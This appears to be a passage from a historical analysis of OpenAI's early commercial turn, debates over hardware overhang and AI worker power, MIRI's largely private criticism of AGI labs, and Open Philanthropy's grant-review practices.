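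Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI without a vote. A lab that needs billions of dollars has to show results before it can raise the next round, and if one company supplies most of its computing power, the lab also depends on how long that company will wait for results. OpenAI announced that the two would build a platform that "will scale to AGI". The effective altruist who had objected to the publicity for GPT-2 pointed out that OpenAI had written "will", rather than that it hoped or would attempt to do this.

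In March 2019, OpenAI made a statement that outsiders could check. It said that its daily work was not changing, that it could do the most good by developing new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Fifteen months later, it began selling access to GPT-3. The critics had predicted commercial pressure, and they were right on this point.

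Still, OpenAI's leaders chose to speed up before they looked for money, so Microsoft can't have been the original cause. Karnofsky was a director at the time, and raising billions of dollars was the sort of decision that came before the board. The cap and the nonprofit's control may partly reflect objections like the one he had reportedly made in 2017 to a for-profit company. If so, he helped change the terms on which OpenAI sped up but didn't stop it from doing so.

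The new structure also let employees own something like shares in a start-up, which OpenAI hoped would attract recruits. An engineer who argued that the lab was moving too fast would be arguing against their own financial interest and that of their colleagues.

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and did nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators and others. She concluded that competition and the need for money had worn away the lab's founding commitment to openness and collaboration. Many interviewees insisted on anonymity because they didn't have permission to talk or feared retaliation.

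The report is relevant to whether employees could object, because it describes their fear of retaliation. Some readers sympathetic to OpenAI were therefore too dismissive in thinking it had the tone of an attack but no revelation to justify it. But the report is better evidence of secrecy and loyalty than of recklessness. A lab can be secretive because it is racing or because it thinks its discoveries are dangerous, and OpenAI's Charter had told the public to expect less publishing.

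Musk, OpenAI's former co-chair, had left its board two years earlier and was commenting from outside when he responded to the report. According to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*, he called for more transparency and regulation. He also tweeted that his confidence in Dario Amodei "for safety is not high".

### Does scaling early prevent a sudden jump?

Some people who feared AI thought a faster pace could make the world safer. They worried about a hardware overhang, which is computing power that nobody is yet using to build the largest possible AI. If researchers discover how to build AGI while the overhang is large, somebody can immediately use the discovery on thousands of times more computers. Building larger models early uses up this spare computing power, so later progress has to wait for new hardware.

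In a LessWrong discussion in August 2020, the questioner, adamShimi, worried that OpenAI was speeding up capabilities research for everyone and drawing attention to it. A user called Veedrac replied with a clear version of this argument, comparing existing methods to uranium. If those methods become dangerous when somebody spends much more money on them, the uranium is already lying around, and OpenAI was refining it in microgram quantities. Veedrac thought the worst outcome would be for researchers to solve all the hard problems without first building larger versions of what they had, because the last step to superhuman AI would then be trivial.

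Veedrac accepted that scaling early might bring AGI slightly closer, but argued that it would let people see what was coming, because further improvements would require research and thought as well as money.

As an invented example, suppose AI becomes dangerous when someone uses 1,000 units of computing power. In the first two cases below, the amount available starts at 100 units and doubles every year. In the third, it triples every year because impressive results attract investors.

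| Year | Labs use everything available | Labs use 10 units until year 6 | Labs use everything and attract investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 300 |
| 2 | 400 | 10 | 900 |
| 3 | 800 | 10 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 10 | |
| 5 | | 10 | |
| 6 | | 6,400 | |

If the labs wait, danger arrives in year 6 instead of year 4, but they jump from 10 units to 6,400 without being able to study anything in between. If they use everything, they can first study systems of 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, which is Veedrac's case for scaling early. But in the last column, where scaling early attracts extra investment, danger arrives in year 3 and the labs have time to study only three weaker systems. Whether scaling early is worth it therefore depends on how much extra investment it attracts.

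GPT-3 was more likely to attract investment than to use up the overhang, because it showed everyone that the overhang existed while using very little of it. Outside estimates put the cost of its computing at a few million dollars, while Veedrac was discussing sums of up to tens of billions. If training cost $5 million and somebody could have spent $10 billion, OpenAI used 0.05% of the available money.

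The argument also assumes that the supply of hardware doesn't depend on what the labs do. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, Lovely saw a conflict between Altman's belief that a smaller overhang would lead to a slower takeoff and his later efforts to increase chip production. Lovely wrote that many people in AI safety expected a larger supply of chips to bring AGI closer and make the takeoff faster.

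People who wanted to wait had to explain what they would do with the extra years. If most useful alignment research requires large models, researchers can't do much until somebody builds them. Many people at OpenAI and elsewhere thought that hardware and other labs largely determined when AGI would arrive, and that little useful alignment work would happen so far in advance. Their opponents thought alignment research needed as much time as possible. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls racing ahead suicidal because people are still too far from knowing how to align AGI.

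### What employees could refuse to do

Staff who disagreed with a lab's pace could do more than argue, because they would be hard to replace. DeepMind's Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. Belfield (2020) used this remark to introduce *Activism by the AI Community*, a study of protests by AI workers between 2013 and 2019.

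Belfield's main example was Project Maven, a contract for Google to provide AI to the US Department of Defense. The public learned of it in March 2018. In April, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract. Google's leaders had wanted the work, so the case is much better evidence of influence than one where staff and managers already agreed.

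To explain the employees' success, Belfield looked at what a dispute would cost each side:

- Skilled staff were scarce. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and Google could not run its AI research with a skeleton crew.
- Google's products needed constant maintenance, so it couldn't simply wait for a dispute to end.
- Google depended on public opinion more than a company such as Palantir, which sells to large clients.
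- The protesters shared a professional culture and were willing to act together. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

Employers had advantages too. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements could stop people from disclosing problems even after they left. Belfield expected more people to train in AI, which would weaken the workers' position unless demand for them grew as fast. He also thought newcomers from a wider range of backgrounds might be less united.

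The first advantage applied even more strongly to OpenAI, which had about 100 staff in March 2019 and relied on a few exceptional researchers. Dependence on public opinion hardly applied, since OpenAI then had no consumer products. Staff's willingness to act together is the most doubtful advantage. Google's staff could oppose a weapons project and keep doing the work they had been hired for, but an OpenAI employee who opposed rapid progress was objecting to most colleagues' main job.

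Belfield also described AI workers as "veto players", people whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Most AI researchers weren't working on autonomous weapons, so they could preserve the status quo by refusing to start. At an AGI lab, the status quo was rapid research. Staff who wanted to slow it down had to change what the lab was already doing, which they couldn't do by refusing to help with something new.

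People inside a lab could more easily use their bargaining power to demand something limited, such as another month of testing before a release. Colleagues who wanted to build AGI quickly could support that without giving up their own work. A demand to halt the next large model would have needed far more of them to agree, and even if it succeeded, it would have stopped only one lab. Obsolete's *AI Worker Power Is Near Its Peak* notes that when Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took the contract.

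## What did MIRI think of the labs, and how much of it was said in public?

Employees who want their lab to slow down have a stronger case if respected outsiders publicly ask for the same thing. MIRI, the oldest group working on alignment, was well placed to make that request. By late 2017 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had a very low opinion of both OpenAI and DeepMind, but the public couldn't read his detailed assessment until May 2022.

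### A welcome and a correction

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote MIRI's welcome to OpenAI on 11 December 2015. He said he had been talking to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman while they put their team together, and that they were keen to make sure AI had a positive impact. He was excited by the launch and optimistic that it would lead to promising new alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research".

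In November 2021 Soares crossed out the sentence about his excitement and optimism, and noted that he had left out "a bunch of pessimism". He also thought the sentence was ambiguous. He had meant that OpenAI would mainly do capabilities research but might also do a good amount of alignment research, and readers could have thought he was hoping for plenty of both.

Soares was recalling his feelings six years later, after Amodei, Christiano and Olah had all left OpenAI, so hindsight may have made him remember more pessimism than he felt. But in 2015 he had an obvious reason to be polite, since he hoped MIRI and OpenAI would work together, and readers of his post at the time would have learned only that the head of MIRI was pleased.

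MIRI soon had a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the labs. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff said they now expected AGI sooner than they had a year or two earlier. If AGI comes soon, few important new labs will have time to appear, and the existing ones will have more influence over the outcome. MIRI therefore planned to concentrate its outreach on OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. It was already working on a research project with DeepMind and said it was on good terms with OpenAI.

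This was also engagement, though MIRI had no money to offer and no board seat. Like Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI a few weeks earlier, it was based on the premise that a handful of existing labs would matter most. MIRI also promised to publish practical guidelines for AGI projects.

### The six dimensions

Yudkowsky wrote something close to those guidelines in November 2017, for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would need. He had often complained that "there is no good guy group in AGI" and that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he listed six requirements and described several levels of performance for each. The lowest three were "token", "improving" and "adequate".

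| Dimension | What the project needs | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People with legal and practical control of the AI who can be trusted with it | Nobody in control opposes alignment or wants an AGI in every household | The whole board understands the danger, and accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the AI if the board tries to release it |
| Research closure | The ability to keep discoveries secret | Staff can leave work unpublished at a moderate personal cost | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
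| Operational security | Protection against theft of the code | Strangers can't wander through the building | A major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | A believable commitment to people's welfare now and in the far future | Nobody talks openly about how good it would be to be dictator | Leaders put not harming humanity ahead of their own bright ideas |
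| Alignment mindset | Someone who can invent new safety measures and has the power to impose them | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI won't automatically do what they want | A proven expert leads the technical work, and everyone expects alignment to be terribly hard |
| Resources | Enough researchers, computers and unpublished ideas to compete | Enough to attract more donors and researchers | A two-year lead over everyone else |

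The demands for secrecy and a long lead come from how Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive. He thought the first team would spend at least a year with a system that it could not yet safely use for anything important. During that year, anyone who had the code could remove its safety features, run it at full power and destroy the world. If only the main ideas leaked, he guessed that a rival could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. A project therefore needed to be more than a year ahead and to leak nothing. If progress is more gradual and early systems are too weak to destroy the world, these requirements are stricter than necessary.

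Yudkowsky ranked OpenAI behind DeepMind on several dimensions. He thought OpenAI was doing significantly better safety research, but that none of it would apply to a serious AGI. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for having adequate resources, because it had so many excellent researchers and unpublished tools. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis had been trying to build a safe lead before Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race, and probably got us all killed". This is Hoffman's complaint about OpenAI in much stronger language, and Yudkowsky gave no more evidence than Hoffman did that DeepMind's lead had been large.

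Yudkowsky also harshly criticized the people in control. Musk was still on OpenAI's board in November 2017, and Yudkowsky wrote that in December 2015 Musk had apparently wanted to publish the code of a superhuman AI. In Yudkowsky's view, if Musk could sway a majority of the board, OpenAI did not have even token-level command. But in January 2016, when Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to AGI, Musk had replied "Yup". Yudkowsky was judging Musk by his public remarks, and OpenAI's leaders were partly to blame for his mistake because they had been much less frank in public than in private.

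Larry Page, whose company Google owned DeepMind, was the other example of a leader who might fail the test. Yudkowsky believed that Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically and might object to alignment as a way of keeping AI "chained up". A legal contract that moved control of the AI from the board to researchers who understood alignment would count as an improvement. The safety agreement that Hodson's sources described at DeepMind was a step in this direction, although it would have given control to an ethics board rather than researchers.

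### Joining, funding or merging with a lab

Yudkowsky's document was discouraging for someone considering a job at OpenAI or DeepMind, since he thought neither was close to being a project worth joining. It was even more discouraging for a donor who wanted to start another lab. He expected that any new project would, by default, understand too little about alignment, and that leaders who lacked this understanding couldn't recognise it in the people they hired. To turn OpenAI into a serious contender, he would probably have started by screening its researchers and founding a separate organisation with those who passed.

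He saw slightly more hope in changing DeepMind. If it put its AGI work in a closed group with good security, trustworthy leaders and someone who really understood alignment, he guessed it "might be possible to save the Earth". So he didn't reject influence over an existing lab in principle, but he thought a lab would have to change in several ways at once before its chances noticeably improved.

He expressed this by placing the labs at the floor of a "logistic success curve". A logistic curve is S-shaped, so it is almost flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. If *x* is the overall quality of a project, its chance of success is

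*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Suppose a good director raises *x* by 1. For a project that starts at −1, the chance of success rises from 27% to 50%. For one that starts at −10, it rises from about 0.005% to 0.012%. These numbers are invented, but they show how Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy could agree that Karnofsky would make OpenAI somewhat more careful and still disagree about whether that was worth anything. Open Philanthropy's case depended on OpenAI being near the steep part of the curve.

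The same curve is a poor reason to give up on a bad lab altogether. A lab at −10 must take many small steps before it reaches the steep part, and each early step looks worthless when judged alone. The argument works against a single board seat with a three-year grant but is weaker against a long programme of reform.

Yudkowsky also held that if a lab with adequate secrecy merges with one whose secrecy is only improving, the combined lab's secrecy is only improving, because the careful group now works inside a leakier organisation. He thought similar remarks applied to other dimensions, such as security. Resources are an exception, since a merged lab has both sets of researchers and computers. This rule complicates the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a careful rival that is close to AGI. A rival that took in OpenAI's staff could lose some of the secrecy that made it worth helping, so OpenAI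 might help more by standing aside, or by lending computers but no people.

The weakest of the six standards is alignment mindset, because outsiders could not apply it themselves. Yudkowsky acknowledged that adding it to a new project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, was the only other person he considered a serious contender, and he wouldn't entirely rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. An outsider had no way to tell whether Yudkowsky had unusual insight or was defining competence as agreement with himself.

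The standards for command, secrecy and security don't have this problem. A director could ask who has legal control of the code, whether staff can refuse to publish a discovery, and whether the lab screens the people it hires. Karnofsky could have used these questions as a checklist, and they would have been more demanding than Open Philanthropy's review questions about whether it agreed with OpenAI's leaders. A reader pointed out a gap in the standards in 2022. Even a perfectly secure lab can't stop its researchers from quitting and starting a competitor with what they have learned, as several of OpenAI's researchers had by then.

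### Who could read it?

The researcher who asked for the list could presumably read it in 2017, as could at least some MIRI staff. When Yudkowsky (2022) published it, Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, explained in the comments that several staff had wanted to release it for years but kept failing to produce a revision they were happy with. Bensinger eventually suggested publishing the draft almost unedited, with reminders that it dated from 2017. Neither he nor Yudkowsky named any other early readers, so we can't tell whether Karnofsky or anyone at OpenAI saw it while Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board.

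MIRI had published a milder form of the main conclusion much earlier. In *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, on 1 December 2017, it told donors that the most likely route to a good future was through an "operationally adequate" project with a technological lead. It named essentially the same criteria and said it didn't believe any existing project met them all. An attentive donor could therefore infer that MIRI considered neither OpenAI nor DeepMind adequate.

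But MIRI didn't name any lab in that assessment or explain how far short they fell. A reader could easily have thought that OpenAI met five criteria and was working on the sixth. In the same appeal, MIRI wrote that it hoped to share its insights with leading developers and was "generally on good terms with" them. Yudkowsky's private comparison of the two labs, and his view that both were hopelessly far behind on alignment, would have been much more useful to someone with a job offer from one of them.

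MIRI promised to say more about the criteria. When a reader asked about this promise, Bensinger replied in the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it felt comfortable publishing. He did explain two of the vaguer terms. Trustworthy command meant, among other things, that non-technical leaders would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abort the project. A commitment to the common good included the humility not to rush ahead with every idea that seemed good.

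By 2022 MIRI's reasons for holding back had weakened. Bensinger wrote that MIRI was less sure of the best path and thought more candid conversations would help. Soares and Yudkowsky also had more time to share their views because they had stopped focusing on their own alignment research, which they felt had failed. Bensinger still thought no AGI project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions. Those projects now included Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, so moving safety-minded researchers to a separate organisation had not been enough to satisfy him.

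### Private by default

MIRI's better-known secrecy was about its technical work. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares's main reason was that alignment ideas might also make AI more powerful. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts, such as what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Soares said this work might turn out like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. That makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and a lab could publish something like it without worry. The work might instead turn out like probability theory, which doesn't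 by itself let a computer recognise a cat but was central to the development of machine learning. In that case, publishing MIRI's ideas might help people build dangerous systems, and it could take many years to find out.

The other reasons were practical. Researchers who had to worry about an idea being misused before they could share it with colleagues tended to avoid thinking of such ideas. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished thoughts. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the discoveries into a few equations.

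MIRI expected the drawbacks to be substantial. It would find it harder to recruit people and judge whether they fitted in, donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support, other scientists would give it less useful criticism, and its collaborations would suffer. MIRI made exceptions, and a researcher who joined after an internship at OpenAI announced that his own work would remain public by default.

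This policy was consistent with what critics asked of OpenAI. MIRI treated its own modest results with the caution that Alexander and Bostrom had recommended to labs close to AGI. But people then had to take MIRI's progress on trust, which made MIRI less useful as a counterweight to the labs.

Soares also gave up the outreach that MIRI had planned in April 2017. He wrote that MIRI was not trying to shift the machine-learning field or influence anyone, since most people worried about AGI were already doing that and MIRI was better at research. He might still share results with a project that was committed to the common good, took security seriously enough and was strongly interested in MIRI's kind of work. No lab met MIRI's standard in 2018.

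None of these reasons explains why MIRI didn't publish its opinion of the labs. Publishing its view that OpenAI's leaders underestimated alignment wouldn't have helped anybody build a more powerful system. The only explanation we have is Bensinger's, that the subject was sensitive and difficult to word.

### Why critics kept quiet

In August 2020, in the LessWrong thread about whether OpenAI was increasing the risk, Vaniver wrote that people talk in public both to work out what is true and to get others to act, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who believes that OpenAI is dangerous may want to change its leaders' minds. A blunt public attack might settle the question faster for readers but make the leaders less willing to listen, so the critic chooses the most persuasive approach, which may be a private conversation.

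The people with the most information are the closest to the lab, and they have colleagues, friends and access to lose. Vaniver pointed out that it is very easy to name three OpenAI researchers who are reducing the risk, but very difficult to name three who are increasing it. The critic might lose friends, and the people named might be in danger. The worry about danger came up on LessWrong more than once. One commenter described a machine-learning researcher who was more afraid of being murdered by someone from the LessWrong community than of superintelligence.

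This unevenness can badly distort the public record. In a group of 100 well-informed people, 80 might think a lab is harmful and 20 might think it is doing good. If a tenth of the critics and half of the supporters speak publicly, the public hears 8 critics and 10 supporters, and a newcomer would conclude that expert opinion was evenly divided.

Hoffman reported in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that he could not find anyone who would defend OpenAI's original plan, which may be a sign of such private doubts. But he may have asked mostly people who shared his outlook. People may also not have wanted to defend the 2015 plan because they knew OpenAI had already moved away from full openness. Still, his report fits what we now know about Soares and Yudkowsky, who were both more critical of OpenAI in private than in public.

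MIRI had a further reason to be tactful. When Open Philanthropy gave it money in 2016, it complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" that made mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, and mentioned unprofessional behaviour by some of MIRI's staff. By November 2017 Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI a much larger grant and Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI. An essay accusing OpenAI's co-founder of probably getting everyone killed would have confirmed the complaint and embarrassed the funder. A sensible grantee would have seen this without being told, though there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to keep quiet or that anyone at MIRI decided to for this reason.

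Non-disparagement agreements may have legally prevented some people from criticising OpenAI. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a commenter was troubled that people had signed such agreements and concluded that an absence of criticism from well-informed people was weaker evidence in OpenAI's favour than one would hope. This is right wherever such agreements existed, but they can't explain MIRI's silence unless its staff had signed them.

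The argument for private criticism is that it can work. A director who raises a concern with OpenAI privately may get a policy changed, whereas if he raised it in the newspapers, people there would soon stop telling him anything. But private criticism helps only the people who hear it, so it gave no warning to the young researchers whom 80,000 Hours was sending to the labs, or to donors who saw OpenAI in a list of AI safety grants.

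### Who judged the grants?

Private criticism of OpenAI could at least have reached Open Philanthropy before it made the grant, depending on whom it asked.

For comparison, when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work for a 2016 grant, MIRI submitted five recent papers or results that it considered particularly noteworthy. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt took part in the review. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

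Open Philanthropy published its estimate that the work reviewed was about what a clever graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It thought the research had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other work it might fund, though it was unsure. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the method OpenAI and DeepMind were using. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. This prediction came true, but it would have come true either way, so it doesn't help us judge whether MIRI had made real progress.

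As a result, MIRI faced the most detailed public criticism of any organisation in the dispute. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing it, along with several anonymised reviews. It did not publish a similarly tough assessment of OpenAI, which received a far larger grant about six months later.

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, drew attention to the difference in a 2017 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He noticed that all four advisers on the MIRI grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured using it for alignment, so they were likely to be sceptical of MIRI's approach. For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have consulted any technical adviser likely to be sceptical of OpenAI, and Christiano and Amodei both worked there. Dai thought this looked bad for a funder trying to avoid blind spots and bias.

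The two advisers' household and family ties to Karnofsky, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed, made this worse. Open Philanthropy had been more careful about a smaller conflict of interest when it reviewed MIRI. It preferred papers by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have worked with MIRI on older papers.

Someone replied to Dai, saying they weren't speaking for Open Philanthropy. They were fairly critical of deep learning but still thought the OpenAI grant was a pretty good idea, so a sceptical adviser would not necessarily have opposed it. They couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and gradually moved towards machine learning. They said Open Philanthropy regularly consulted MIRI's staff, but they didn't know whether it had consulted them about OpenAI. They agreed that the public account of the grant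 didn't reflect well on Open Philanthropy and that people were right to demand better.

Dai answered with a list of people who knew MIRI's work well, including Stuart Armstrong, who had helped develop the 2013 race model, and Abram Demski, who later joined MIRI. He had seen other complaints about the grant but hadn't considered that a shared background in machine learning might have given the whole group the same blind spot.

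The reply is convincing about Christiano's knowledge of MIRI. Open Philanthropy reported that he had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which is hard to reconcile with simple bias. But Dai was asking who had made the case against OpenAI, and an expert on MIRI who worked at OpenAI was badly placed to make it.

One can reasonably defend using different procedures. MIRI mainly produced research, so it made sense to have experts read its papers. Open Philanthropy valued the OpenAI grant mainly for the partnership, and eight academics couldn't have said much about how useful Karnofsky would be on the board. But people who understood races between labs could have helped. Armstrong could have explained when an extra competitor increases the risk, and Yudkowsky would presumably have told Open Philanthropy roughly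 what he wrote that November. Open Philanthropy might still have made the grant after listening to them.

The advisers' shared outlook also affected a premise of the grant. In its account of the 2016 MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that safety research seemed most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge capabilities research, a view it said was based primarily on its own intuitions and those of its technical advisers. That view favors placing safety researchers inside labs, and by March 2017 two of those advisers had such jobs at a lab. They may well have taken the jobs because they already held that view, but the advisers' agreement gave Open Philanthropy weaker support for it than four independent opinions would have.

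Dai could make his objection because Open Philanthropy had named its advisers and where they worked. A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that soon afterwards, from August 2017, it disclosed personal relationships only internally by default, and that it did not require staff with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision.
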